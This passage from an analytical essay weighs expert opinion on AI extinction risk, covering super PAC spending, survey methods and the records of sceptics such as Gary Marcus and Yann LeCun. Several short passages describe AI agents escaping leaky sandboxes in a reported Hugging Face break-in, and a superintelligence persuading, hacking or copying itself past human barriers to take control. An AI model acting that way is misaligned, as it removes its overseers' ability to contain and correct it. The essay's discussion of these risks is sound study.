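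Gage puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. The industry's side spent $27.9 million, and groups favouring safeguards or hostile to the industry spent $44.4 million. Stan, using a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million. By Gage's count, the opponents of regulation were outspent in these elections, so it is hard to present them as the only side with money. But much of the money for safeguards also comes from an AI company.

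The AI industry is too divided to be a likely suspect in any single plot. Altman has called for ways to pace AI development, while Brockman, his company's president, pays for a campaign against strict rules. An industry united behind regulatory capture would not have spent so much on both sides. Someone could still suspect that Leading the Future wants a national law because big companies would find it easier to influence one legislature than fifty. The network answers that regulation entrenches big companies and helps China.

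Both camps also pay for publicity. In May, The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, highlighted a WIRED investigation that found Leading the Future's nonprofit arm had used influencers without disclosing who was paying. The safety group ControlAI paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Leading the Future faces the more serious question about disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog alleges broke election rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

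Donors spent this money to influence laws and elections. Someone could oppose state regulation and still think a catastrophe quite possible, so none of the spending is evidence about the risk of extinction.

### Who was behind the September backlash

Johnston's investigation for the newsletter Model Republic, published on 25 September 2026, is the main attempt to trace the backlash against AI safety advocates. Johnston sorted the tweets he collected into nine lines of attack. They included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability law could take the place of regulation. Of these four, only the last is a substantial argument about policy. All nine became more common straight after Coxon's resignation.

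Many of the loudest accounts belonged to Leading the Future, Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm, the White House, or groups and commentators close to them. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) also dates the administration's attacks on effective altruism to that week. Johnston concludes that the people who accuse AI safety of being a paid influence campaign are running something similar.

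Johnston's evidence is stronger on who was loud than on whether they coordinated. Coxon's post spread so widely that many critics would probably have responded at about the same time without anyone organising them. Johnston also searched for accounts promoting the backlash, so his sample can't show what share of sceptics have industry ties. He acknowledges that some prominent critics have no such ties that he knows of, and that well-funded groups are also promoting fear of AI.

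Johnston is a party to the dispute. He runs the Midas Project, which describes itself as an AI safety organization and publishes Model Republic. OpenAI has subpoenaed the project, as he discusses in Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. According to its fundraising page, the project refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. That policy protects it from financial pressure from them, but the stated ban doesn't cover donors who want people to take AI risk seriously.

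Public records are better evidence because readers don't have to trust the reporter. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Utah company filing for Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Two of the group's three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm founded by David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI. Hashim writes for Transformer, which gets most of its money from the largest funder of AI safety, but anyone can look up the filing.

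Craft says it is not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. In March, the group pledged to spend $100 million on the elections. Hashim reports that the money never arrived and that the group's super PAC dissolved without spending anything.

Sceptics have answered by making the same accusation against safety groups. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, describes a premeditated effort by political committees, charities and research groups to win public support for a slowdown. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to the people who policed disinformation on social media, and objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders. Her views on immigration have no bearing on whether METR measures AI models correctly.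 The charge that safety groups share donors is more relevant, as it would be for any witnesses who depend on the same money.

### Sceptics who sell AI

Some sceptics have as much at stake financially as the executives who warn about AI. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. LeCun also thinks large language models are a dead end, and if his company is trying something else, it benefits when investors agree with him. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI, and stricter rules could reduce what their investments earn.

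But Alexander's defence of Amodei also applies to LeCun. LeCun was already playing down the danger in 2014, long before he had this company to promote, although he had by then joined Facebook. He is probably sincere, but sincerity does little to make his view or Amodei's more accurate. Industry money is an even weaker explanation for the views of Ball and Lennard, who attack the AI companies.

A person's financial interest may explain little of what they say about AI risk. Musk, for example, called the alarm over Coxon's resignation a "psy op", but on 14 September he said that when so many people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". He owned an AI company both times, so owning one can't explain the difference between the two statements.

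## Measure what experts now believe

Musk's second remark relied on how many AI company employees are worried. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by 1,171 of them, warns of "a real risk" that progress will outrun our ability to control the systems it produces. But only people who agree with a letter sign it. We need to know the majority view before calling anyone a dissenter, and finding that out requires surveys that also reach people who disagree with the letter.

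The 2024 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the newest large survey to ask about extinction, and Alexander cites it against the corporate-plot theory. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the survey since 2016, and she and her colleagues published the 2024 results in September 2026. Over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Alexander adds that 72% wanted the field to give safety research more priority.

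This is probably a small rise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in the 2023 round gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. The 2024 figure is near the top of that range or just above it. Alexander thinks the numbers would be higher today. That is plausible, since the researchers answered well before the incidents of 2026, but nobody has yet repeated the question.

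Researchers disagree more than the median alone shows. In 2023, the 1,321 researchers who answered the most general version of the question gave a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Because the lower half of the answers averaged at most 5%, the upper half must have averaged at least 27%. Still, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

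"Experts think AI will kill us" is therefore a poor summary. Someone who answers 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that the disaster will not happen. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported warnings from people in the industry that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. Some insiders do give odds ten or more times the 2023 median. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports estimates of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI if governments and companies do nothing to slow down.

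### Who answers, and how the wording moves them

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 15% replied. If worried researchers were keener to reply, the results exaggerate the worry. Paul Christiano worked out a rough size for this effect in a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. The general formula is

true share = *s* ÷ (*s* + *r* × (1 − *s*))

where *s* is the share of respondents who are worried and *r* is how many times likelier a worried researcher is to reply than an unworried one. Christiano took *s* as 40% and *r* as 3, which brings the true share down to about 18%. With the same *r*, the 2024 figure of just over half would drop to about a quarter. To bring it down to 5%, worried researchers would have to be about 19 times likelier to reply.

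A bias that large is hard to believe. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people quit in annoyance when extinction came up. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace also found that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall.

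Uncontrolled selection of respondents can still heavily skew a survey's result. When organisers asked the audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk a version of the same question, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but the answer was probably so high mainly because people who attend such an event are already worried.

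The survey's wording is a more serious weakness. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The first asked about "future AI advances" in general, the second added a limit of 100 years, and the third asked only about extinction or disempowerment through "human inability to control" advanced AI. Losing control is one way for AI advances to end in disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median answer in 2023 was 10% for that version and 5% for the general one. Mentioning a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

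Forecasts of dates moved even more. In 2023 the researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave even odds that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction steers people towards the subject, and pointed to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism.

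People also handle very small probabilities badly. Karger and colleagues found that one group's estimates of the probability of extinction fell nearly a millionfold when they first mentioned some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers as "1 in X". Grace replies that an AI researcher who meant 0.0001% would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that respondents who had thought hard about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. Both points are good reasons to think that the typical researcher does not regard the risk as negligible, but they don't show that 5% is more accurate than 2% or 15%. Grace herself calls such forecasts inconsistent and unreliable.

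### What researchers say when nobody mentions extinction

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked 4,260 researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, instead of asking for probabilities (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. The team announced this result in a Responsible AI UK article headlined "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not".

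That headline misrepresents the result. Each person could name only one worry, and the team sorted the answers into about fifty categories, so no single worry was common. Malicious use came top at 10.6%, while jobs had 7.1% and bias 4.5%. The headline's reasoning would also imply that AI researchers are not concerned about unemployment or discrimination. Another 4% wrote about alignment and control, and 1% about human disempowerment, which AI Impacts would have counted with extinction. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could also sensibly name misinformation as the top worry, because it is already happening.

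The London team does have good evidence against the idea that experts generally dread AI. Only 9% of its respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey. Researchers in companies were also more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much, which counts somewhat against the theory that companies spread fear to sell their products.

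The team's sample is larger than Grace's but not clearly better. The team invited 99,516 people and offered no payment. Its reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, but the answers it analysed came from 4.3% of those invited.

O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, who grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. About 21% were simply positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Because so many researchers hold both views, a journalist can find a hopeful majority by asking only about benefits, or a fearful one by asking only about risks.

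### Forecasts of mass death

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, about a different disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at intellectual and physical work.

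| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who accepted both rows and thought the scenarios equally likely would put the chance by 2100 at 6%. That is close to the AI Impacts medians, though the forecasts cover different events. For example, people could lose control of their future without mass deaths, and AI could help terrorists kill a billion people while still under human control.

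The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the superforecasters gave 70%. The general public was less worried than either group on this question, giving 35%.

### Whose opinion counts for which claim

O'Donovan and colleagues object that surveys like Grace's treat AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. The researchers' forecasting record supports the objection. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by 2030. Results soon after the survey closed suggested that both figures were much too low. Knowing how to build a system gives someone an advantage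 in judging claim (a), that very capable AI will arrive within decades, but evidently a modest one.

Grace argues that the answers are useful even if they are poor forecasts, because many people had assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried. The answers are also evidence against Karnofsky's guess in 2012 that experts privately had a refutation. In 2016, when AI Impacts first asked, the median researcher already gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and people with a refutation would have answered close to zero.

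Grace can show that enthusiasts did not inflate the 5%, because people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same figure. But by Goldman's test, agreement from such people adds very little. Surveying only those who study AI catastrophe would not help, because worried people are more likely to enter that field.

Claim (c) also depends on war and politics. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that a majority of American national security professionals put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. Someone might find even a 1% risk intolerable, so the result is better evidence of respondents' values than of the odds.

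Political experts disagree about how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI, which affects the risk of a catastrophe. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to build it in 2035, and 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would. Dozens of developers would be harder to regulate than a few, and would give terrorists and careless governments more chances to cause a catastrophe.

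### Opinion on each claim

| Claim | Most relevant figures | State of expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Very capable AI within decades | 51% call general AI inevitable and 24% disagree (2024) | Majority, probably larger now; split on dates and methods |
| (b) Unintended aims | 72% want more priority for safety research (2024) | Wide support for studying it; less clear how many expect hidden aims |
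| (c) Could be catastrophic | Over half give at least 10% (2024); LEAP medians of 2% to 10% by 2100 (2026) | Majority treat it as a real possibility; wide split on the odds |
| (d) Nearly certain by default | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (2023) | Small minority |

The figures for (a) are from O'Donovan and colleagues, who did not define general AI or ask when it would arrive. They also report a survey of 475 members of the AAAI, the scientific society whose panel had been sceptical in 2009. In that survey, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general AI. This doesn't contradict the 51%, because a researcher can expect general AI to come from some other method.

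Opinion on (a) has probably moved since. An academic AI researcher writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it is now very hard to find concrete tasks that colleagues are sure AI won't manage soon. That is one person's impression, and although it fits the events of 2026, it doesn't amount to agreement with the boldest timetables. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half the variation in those forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

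On (b), wanting more safety research is only indirect evidence, since a researcher might want it in order to make chatbots more reliable.

For (d), the mean limits how many researchers could have been nearly certain of disaster. If more than 18% of the 2023 respondents had answered 90% or higher, those answers alone would have pushed the mean above 16.2%. The true share was probably far smaller. The limit is only approximate for (d), because (d) is about what will happen unless people change course. Someone could accept (d) and still answer 30% if they expected that change to come in time.

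Support for slowing down is a poor guide to any of these beliefs. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A researcher could want that because they worry about job losses or cyberattacks, or because they think even a 5% chance of extinction is far too high.

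Whether someone is a dissenter therefore depends on the probability they defend. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 2% is below the median, but nearly half the respondents in 2024 also answered below 10%. A researcher who says zero, or above 90%, is much further from most colleagues' estimates.

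## Test sceptics' claims to be the new dissenters

Yann LeCun puts the chance of extinction so close to zero that he counts as a dissenter on claim (c), that AI could be catastrophic. Most other well-known sceptics reject narrower claims, and many AI researchers agree with them on some of those points. We need to know which claim a sceptic rejects before we can judge a complaint of being shut out.

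### What each sceptic denies

Gary Marcus denies that making language models bigger will lead to general intelligence, but he expects machines to reach it eventually. When the journalist Casey Newton suggested otherwise in late 2024, Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that he always says general AI will come, "just not soon". He would bet a lot on diminishing returns but wouldn't "bet the entire species on it", and he wants governments to start work on a global treaty now because treaties tend to take a decade. He therefore shares some of the concern about AI risk, though he rejects (d), near-certain catastrophe.

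LeCun denies that capable AI would be hard to control. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun said in Seoul that developing AI with proper safety standards would be safer than building jets. He argued that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no machine with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and take over.

Some philosophers dispute the arguments themselves, as David Thorstad does in his objection to the intelligence explosion. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered the argument that competition will breed selfish machines by comparing AI development with the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility. But they granted that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

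The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object to giving extinction so much attention when AI is already harming people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gebru regards the talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Bender and Gebru also helped to popularise the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat a lot with little understanding. Aaronson used the phrase as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), then had to add a note for readers who took it literally. The proof is strong evidence that models do more than repeat, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before, but it has no bearing on whether companies use AI to discriminate or spy on people.

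Many sceptics make their case without claiming that anyone has mistreated them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In Cerf's interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), Jordan, a founder of modern machine learning, calls superintelligence a "science-fiction term". He finds it harmful that such talk has become the dominant discourse, but he doesn't say that anyone has tried to silence him.

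These people don't form a single camp. Jordan dismisses AI executives' calls for a slowdown as "theater" meant to protect their companies, while LeCun told Forlini that the executives' warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Marcus criticises LeCun for playing down AI's risks, and he lists LeCun among the famous people who ridiculed his work.

### Marcus's 2022 essay, claim by claim

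That work was Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that deep learning is good at recognising patterns but unreliable with anything unfamiliar. He wanted researchers to combine it with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules and codes that ordinary software uses. In early 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus said the essay had been "demonized" and had stood the test of time.

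The essay is hard to score because it gives few dates and often uses "may" or "perhaps". The verdicts below treat its criticisms as forecasts that the weaknesses it identified would last unless researchers changed their approach.

| Claim in March 2022 | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling may already be near diminishing returns | Much more capable models within months, and again in later years | Wrong about the timing |
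| "Scaling laws" are observations that may not hold for ever | Companies added other methods as well as size | Right, though a cautious claim |
| Bigger models become more fluent but no more trustworthy | Far fewer absurd answers, but models still invent facts | Too strong, about a real problem |
| Deep learning alone struggles with reasoning and even arithmetic | Gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | Wrong as a forecast |
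| Radiology is harder for AI than Hinton said in 2016 | Hinton's five-year deadline had already passed | Right, but not a forecast |
| Scaling may not deliver safe driverless cars | Driverless taxis in several cities, with a good safety record and some odd failures | Mostly too pessimistic, but not a clean test of scaling |
| Hybrids of deep learning and symbols are the best way forward | Many leading systems use symbolic tools | Partly right, but vague |

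The claim in the essay's title, that deep learning was hitting a wall, has held up worst. Marcus himself notes that OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August 2022, five months after the essay came out, and he calls that model a "huge advance". He later argued in his defence that companies then needed new techniques, such as letting a model work on a problem for longer before it answers. That supports his view that size alone isn't enough. But the new techniques still train and run deep neural networks, so their success counts against the title's claim.

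Two of the five points in his 2025 claim of vindication don't come from the essay. He admits that the essay did not predict that there would be exactly one more big leap, and that he spelled out the idea of a price war only in later articles. He also concedes that he did not foresee how well research assistants such as OpenAI's Deep Research would work.

After a big machine-learning conference in December 2025, Marcus declared victory again in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, mainly because prominent researchers had come to agree with him. Their agreement doesn't prove him right, and it undermines his position as a dissenter. Most respondents in the survey of AAAI members shared his doubts about scaling, so Marcus is in the majority on his central claim.

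On reasoning, the essay described a prompt in which a thirsty person with a cold has mixed a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. The language model GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus argues that later models get such examples right because their training data now includes discussion of them, while the general weakness remains. That may explain the juice example, but it doesn't explain the 2025 Olympiad results, because those problems were new and the systems from Google and OpenAI solved them in ordinary language, without a separate program to check their logic.

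The evidence from driverless cars is mixed. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's own finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California barred Waymo's cars from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure, the kind of unusual scene Marcus had warned about. Waymo also relies on laser sensors and detailed maps, so its success doesn't show that scaling alone was enough.

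Marcus's prediction about hybrids is probably his best, but it would be hard to refute. He cites the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as support because its training used a rule-based program to mark some answers. According to PulseAugur's summary of a later post, he also cites Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. If a neural network counts as a hybrid whenever it uses ordinary software or learns from it, nearly every successful system will confirm the prediction.

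The Riemann proof is better evidence for Marcus, since Claude worked with Lean, a symbolic proof checker. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but credits much of it to Alpöge's guidance, to Lean, and to a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years building. He compares it to Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997, which led to little outside chess. He makes the comparison because a computer can check a proof but can't check most work in medicine or business.

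Eliezer Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same fact. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the methods should carry over to anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". They therefore agree that AI improves fastest where a machine can check the answer, but disagree about how much important work is like that. The next few years of automated AI research should favour one of them. Yudkowsky also points out that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it around 2035.

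In a broader check, davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT extract and score 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's newsletter. As of March 2026, more of the checkable claims were right than wrong, and specific technical criticisms did best. This is a point in Marcus's favour, although a simple count gives an easy claim as much weight as a bold one.

He has also made a forecast that can be clearly proved wrong. In Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he bet the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of that year. Marcus pays $2,000 to charity if he is wrong, and Brundage pays $20,000 if Marcus is right. These odds favour Marcus if AI's chance of success is below 10 in 11, or about 91%, so a win for him would be stronger evidence against Brundage's judgement than for his own.

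### What the dispute cost Marcus

Marcus writes that his campaign against scaling "nearly cost me my career" and that the machine-learning community has "unwelcomed" him. He describes extensive ridicule from Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and LeCun, and hate mail from their followers. In the 2022 essay he also recalls that when he asked Geoffrey Hinton a question over coffee at a Stanford workshop in 2015, Hinton told him to go away. He doesn't say which job, grant or invitation he lost or nearly lost.

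Marcus has had a large audience outside the field. He has testified to the US Senate, and his newsletter had over 90,000 subscribers by late 2025. Hoffmann interviewed him in *‘Not on the Best Path’* for the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the Turing Award. In October 2026 he announced in *Marcus on AI* that he had met Pope Leo XIV.

Having an audience doesn't prove that colleagues treated him fairly, because a famous researcher can still be unable to get funding from the field. But the public evidence shows mockery and some rudeness, while the claim about his career rests only on his own word. How colleagues treated him doesn't show whether he was right about deep learning.

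### In what sense LeCun is an outsider

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so he is an insider by any ordinary standard. He dissents from the strategy of the leading AI companies. French Tech Journal reports that at the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026, he said people who expect language models to reach superintelligence "took the pill, and now they're hypnotized". He argues that companies hire the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so nobody can risk trying anything else.

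LeCun has a reasonable point about monoculture. If nearly all the money goes into one method, the lack of results from other methods is weak evidence that they don't work. But he has been able to try his own method. Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was raising $1 billion for it. Most academics in the AAAI survey also share his doubts about scaling, and he is outnumbered mainly in the companies that spend the most.

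LeCun both won and lost arguments at Meta. He and the company's technology chief pressed for the open release of its Llama 2 model, and Mark Zuckerberg eventually agreed. In 2025 a reorganisation drew LeCun's research group into short-term projects, and there was talk of restricting what its members could publish. He left, and says he isn't bitter. A restriction on publishing would have been a real penalty, but it would have come from an employer protecting its business, not from people worried about extinction.

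He used "medieval obscurantist" for anyone who would block open language models because they think the models are dangerous. That is a label, but he also argued that email brought spam and scams and people dealt with those. His argument works for harms that people can survive and learn from, but not for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the first failure might be irreversible and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

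LeCun uses labels as freely as his opponents do. In The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, he describes people who preach AI doom as "apocalyptic cults", and he told Forlini that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "deluded" and "crazy". If being ridiculed were evidence of being right, his remarks would count in favour of the people he thinks are wrong.

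His forecasts have a mixed record. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 chatbots were correctly answering questions about this. In Seoul he said that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. Six weeks later the Riemann proof showed how large the exception for mathematics is, though he had stated that exception in advance. He has also said that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" will not exist in 2027, which we can soon check.

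LeCun's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is less reassuring than he intends. He says that OpenAI's agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. Jordan also blames bad engineering. But agents that do what someone asked and produce results nobody wanted still fit the modest version of claim (b), unintended aims. LeCun also says that such incidents are "totally preventable". That claim would gain support if they became rare as containment improved, and lose it if more capable agents kept getting out.

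LeCun is an eminent expert, so the low starting odds for outsiders don't apply to him. But as Swoboda and colleagues point out, he and Hinton disagree so widely that at least one side's leading experts must be fundamentally wrong about the risk.

### Appeals to Galileo

Sceptics of AI risk seem to rarely compare themselves to Galileo. Vatican Observatory's *Galileo Condemned by AI* uses him to make a different point. It quotes researchers who argue that a language model trained on everything people had written by 1633 would repeat the consensus against Galileo if asked whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Their argument is about whether such models can produce new ideas, and the Riemann proof answers only part of it, because no consensus opposed the proof.

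Monroe (2026) comes closest to calling the sceptics martyrs in *The AGI Inquisition*, a blog post about attacks on Gebru, Bender and two other researchers, Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij. He writes that people who ask for evidence about general AI are now treated as heretics, but he doesn't argue that the attacks prove the critics right. He ends with the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that "nature cannot be fooled", an appeal to evidence.

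More often sceptics only imply the comparison. LeCun casts his opponents as the medieval Church, Marcus tells a story of ridicule followed by vindication, and Ball portrays the AI industry as having imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. None of them quite commits the Galileo gambit, because each also offers reasons, but readers may mistake the story of mistreatment for a further reason. Dissent from AI risk concern also has powerful supporters, including a US president who called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

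### When penalties do matter

Although persecution doesn't make a view more likely to be true, it can make other people's agreement worth less. Suppose an expert's private judgement of a claim is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that a share *f* of the experts who privately reject the claim endorse it in public because they are afraid. The likelihood ratio of a public endorsement is then

(0.7 + 0.3*f*) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*f*)

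With no fear, *f* is 0 and the ratio is about 2.3. If half the doubters pretend to agree, it falls to about 1.3, and if all of them do, it is 1 and the endorsement is worthless. For an expert who rejects the claim openly, the ratio is

0.3(1 − *f*) ÷ 0.7(1 − *f*) = 3/7

as long as at least some doubters speak up. It stays the same however common fear is. An expert who defies a penalty has shown courage and probably sincerity, but on these assumptions that rejection is no stronger as evidence than one that cost nothing. Anyone who complains of penalties can fairly ask us to discount the consensus, but not to add a bonus for bravery.

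AI companies have imposed the best-documented penalties, on people in both camps. In December 2020 Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper that introduced the term "stochastic parrots". Managers had asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She says the company fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the AI ethics team with Gebru, for breaking its rules on confidential documents.

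People who warn about catastrophe have faced similar pressure. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint to the US financial regulator in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that restrictive agreements kept staff from telling officials about safety risks. Daniel Kokotajlo had risked his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign such an agreement. Marcus says that after Jacob Coxon resigned, people called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

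Monroe's evidence of harassment is harder to weigh. Readers can look for examples of misogyny on the four researchers' social media accounts, as he tells them to. He also says that companies "surely" organised part of the harassment, but gives no evidence. He blames AI enthusiasts as well as people who fear AI, and often regards them as the same people, so his account doesn't show that AI safety advocates are punishing sceptics.

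Together, these cases give us good reason to infer little from silence inside AI companies. Surveys that publish answers without names are more useful, and they show wide disagreement about extinction risk, which we would not expect if fear had made researchers conform.

### Arguments that don't depend on mistreatment

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that sceptics had made their case mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, and that few academic papers set it out rigorously. They rebuilt three popular arguments as premises and conclusions, with no reference to persecution in any of them, and judged all three too weak to justify ignoring existential risk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

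The argument from distraction holds that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. They cite Erich Grunewald, who found in 2023 that interest in AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organisations had held steady or grown. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks.

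A more modest version of the argument survives. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that some research on extinction is worthwhile but that it shouldn't rank beside pandemics and nuclear war. They give an example of a real conflict, in which limits on releasing open models might reduce one danger while making AI less transparent and helping monopolies. They also compare the worry to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation justifies a life of religion. The comparison works against anyone who multiplies a minute probability by an infinite loss. But a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is a finite expected loss of 80 million lives, so the dispute is then about whether 1% is right.

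A second argument is that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and greed, so fixing those would be enough. LeCun and Jordan come close to this argument when they blame poor engineering for the Hugging Face incident. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision counts as a human failing, the premise is true of any technology and therefore uninformative. Engineers would still have to study the extreme scenarios to work out which failings could lead to disaster. Improving the engineering is still sound advice, since a better sandbox helps whichever side is right.

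The strongest of the three is that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Pinker put it most briefly in his 2018 book, where he advised anyone worried about a doomsday computer: "don't build one". Richards and colleagues add that AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs. A machine that killed everyone before robots could do all that work would soon stop running, so it would have reason to keep people alive. Robots are improving more slowly than software, and people would see the economy becoming fully automated.

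Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could persuade, hack or copy itself past any such barrier. They assume a great deal, because being clever wouldn't immediately give it factories. Its dependence on human labour is a good reason to doubt the shortest timetables for extinction. This lowers (d) more than (c), since an AI could kill a great many people by mistake, or take control while people kept the power stations running.

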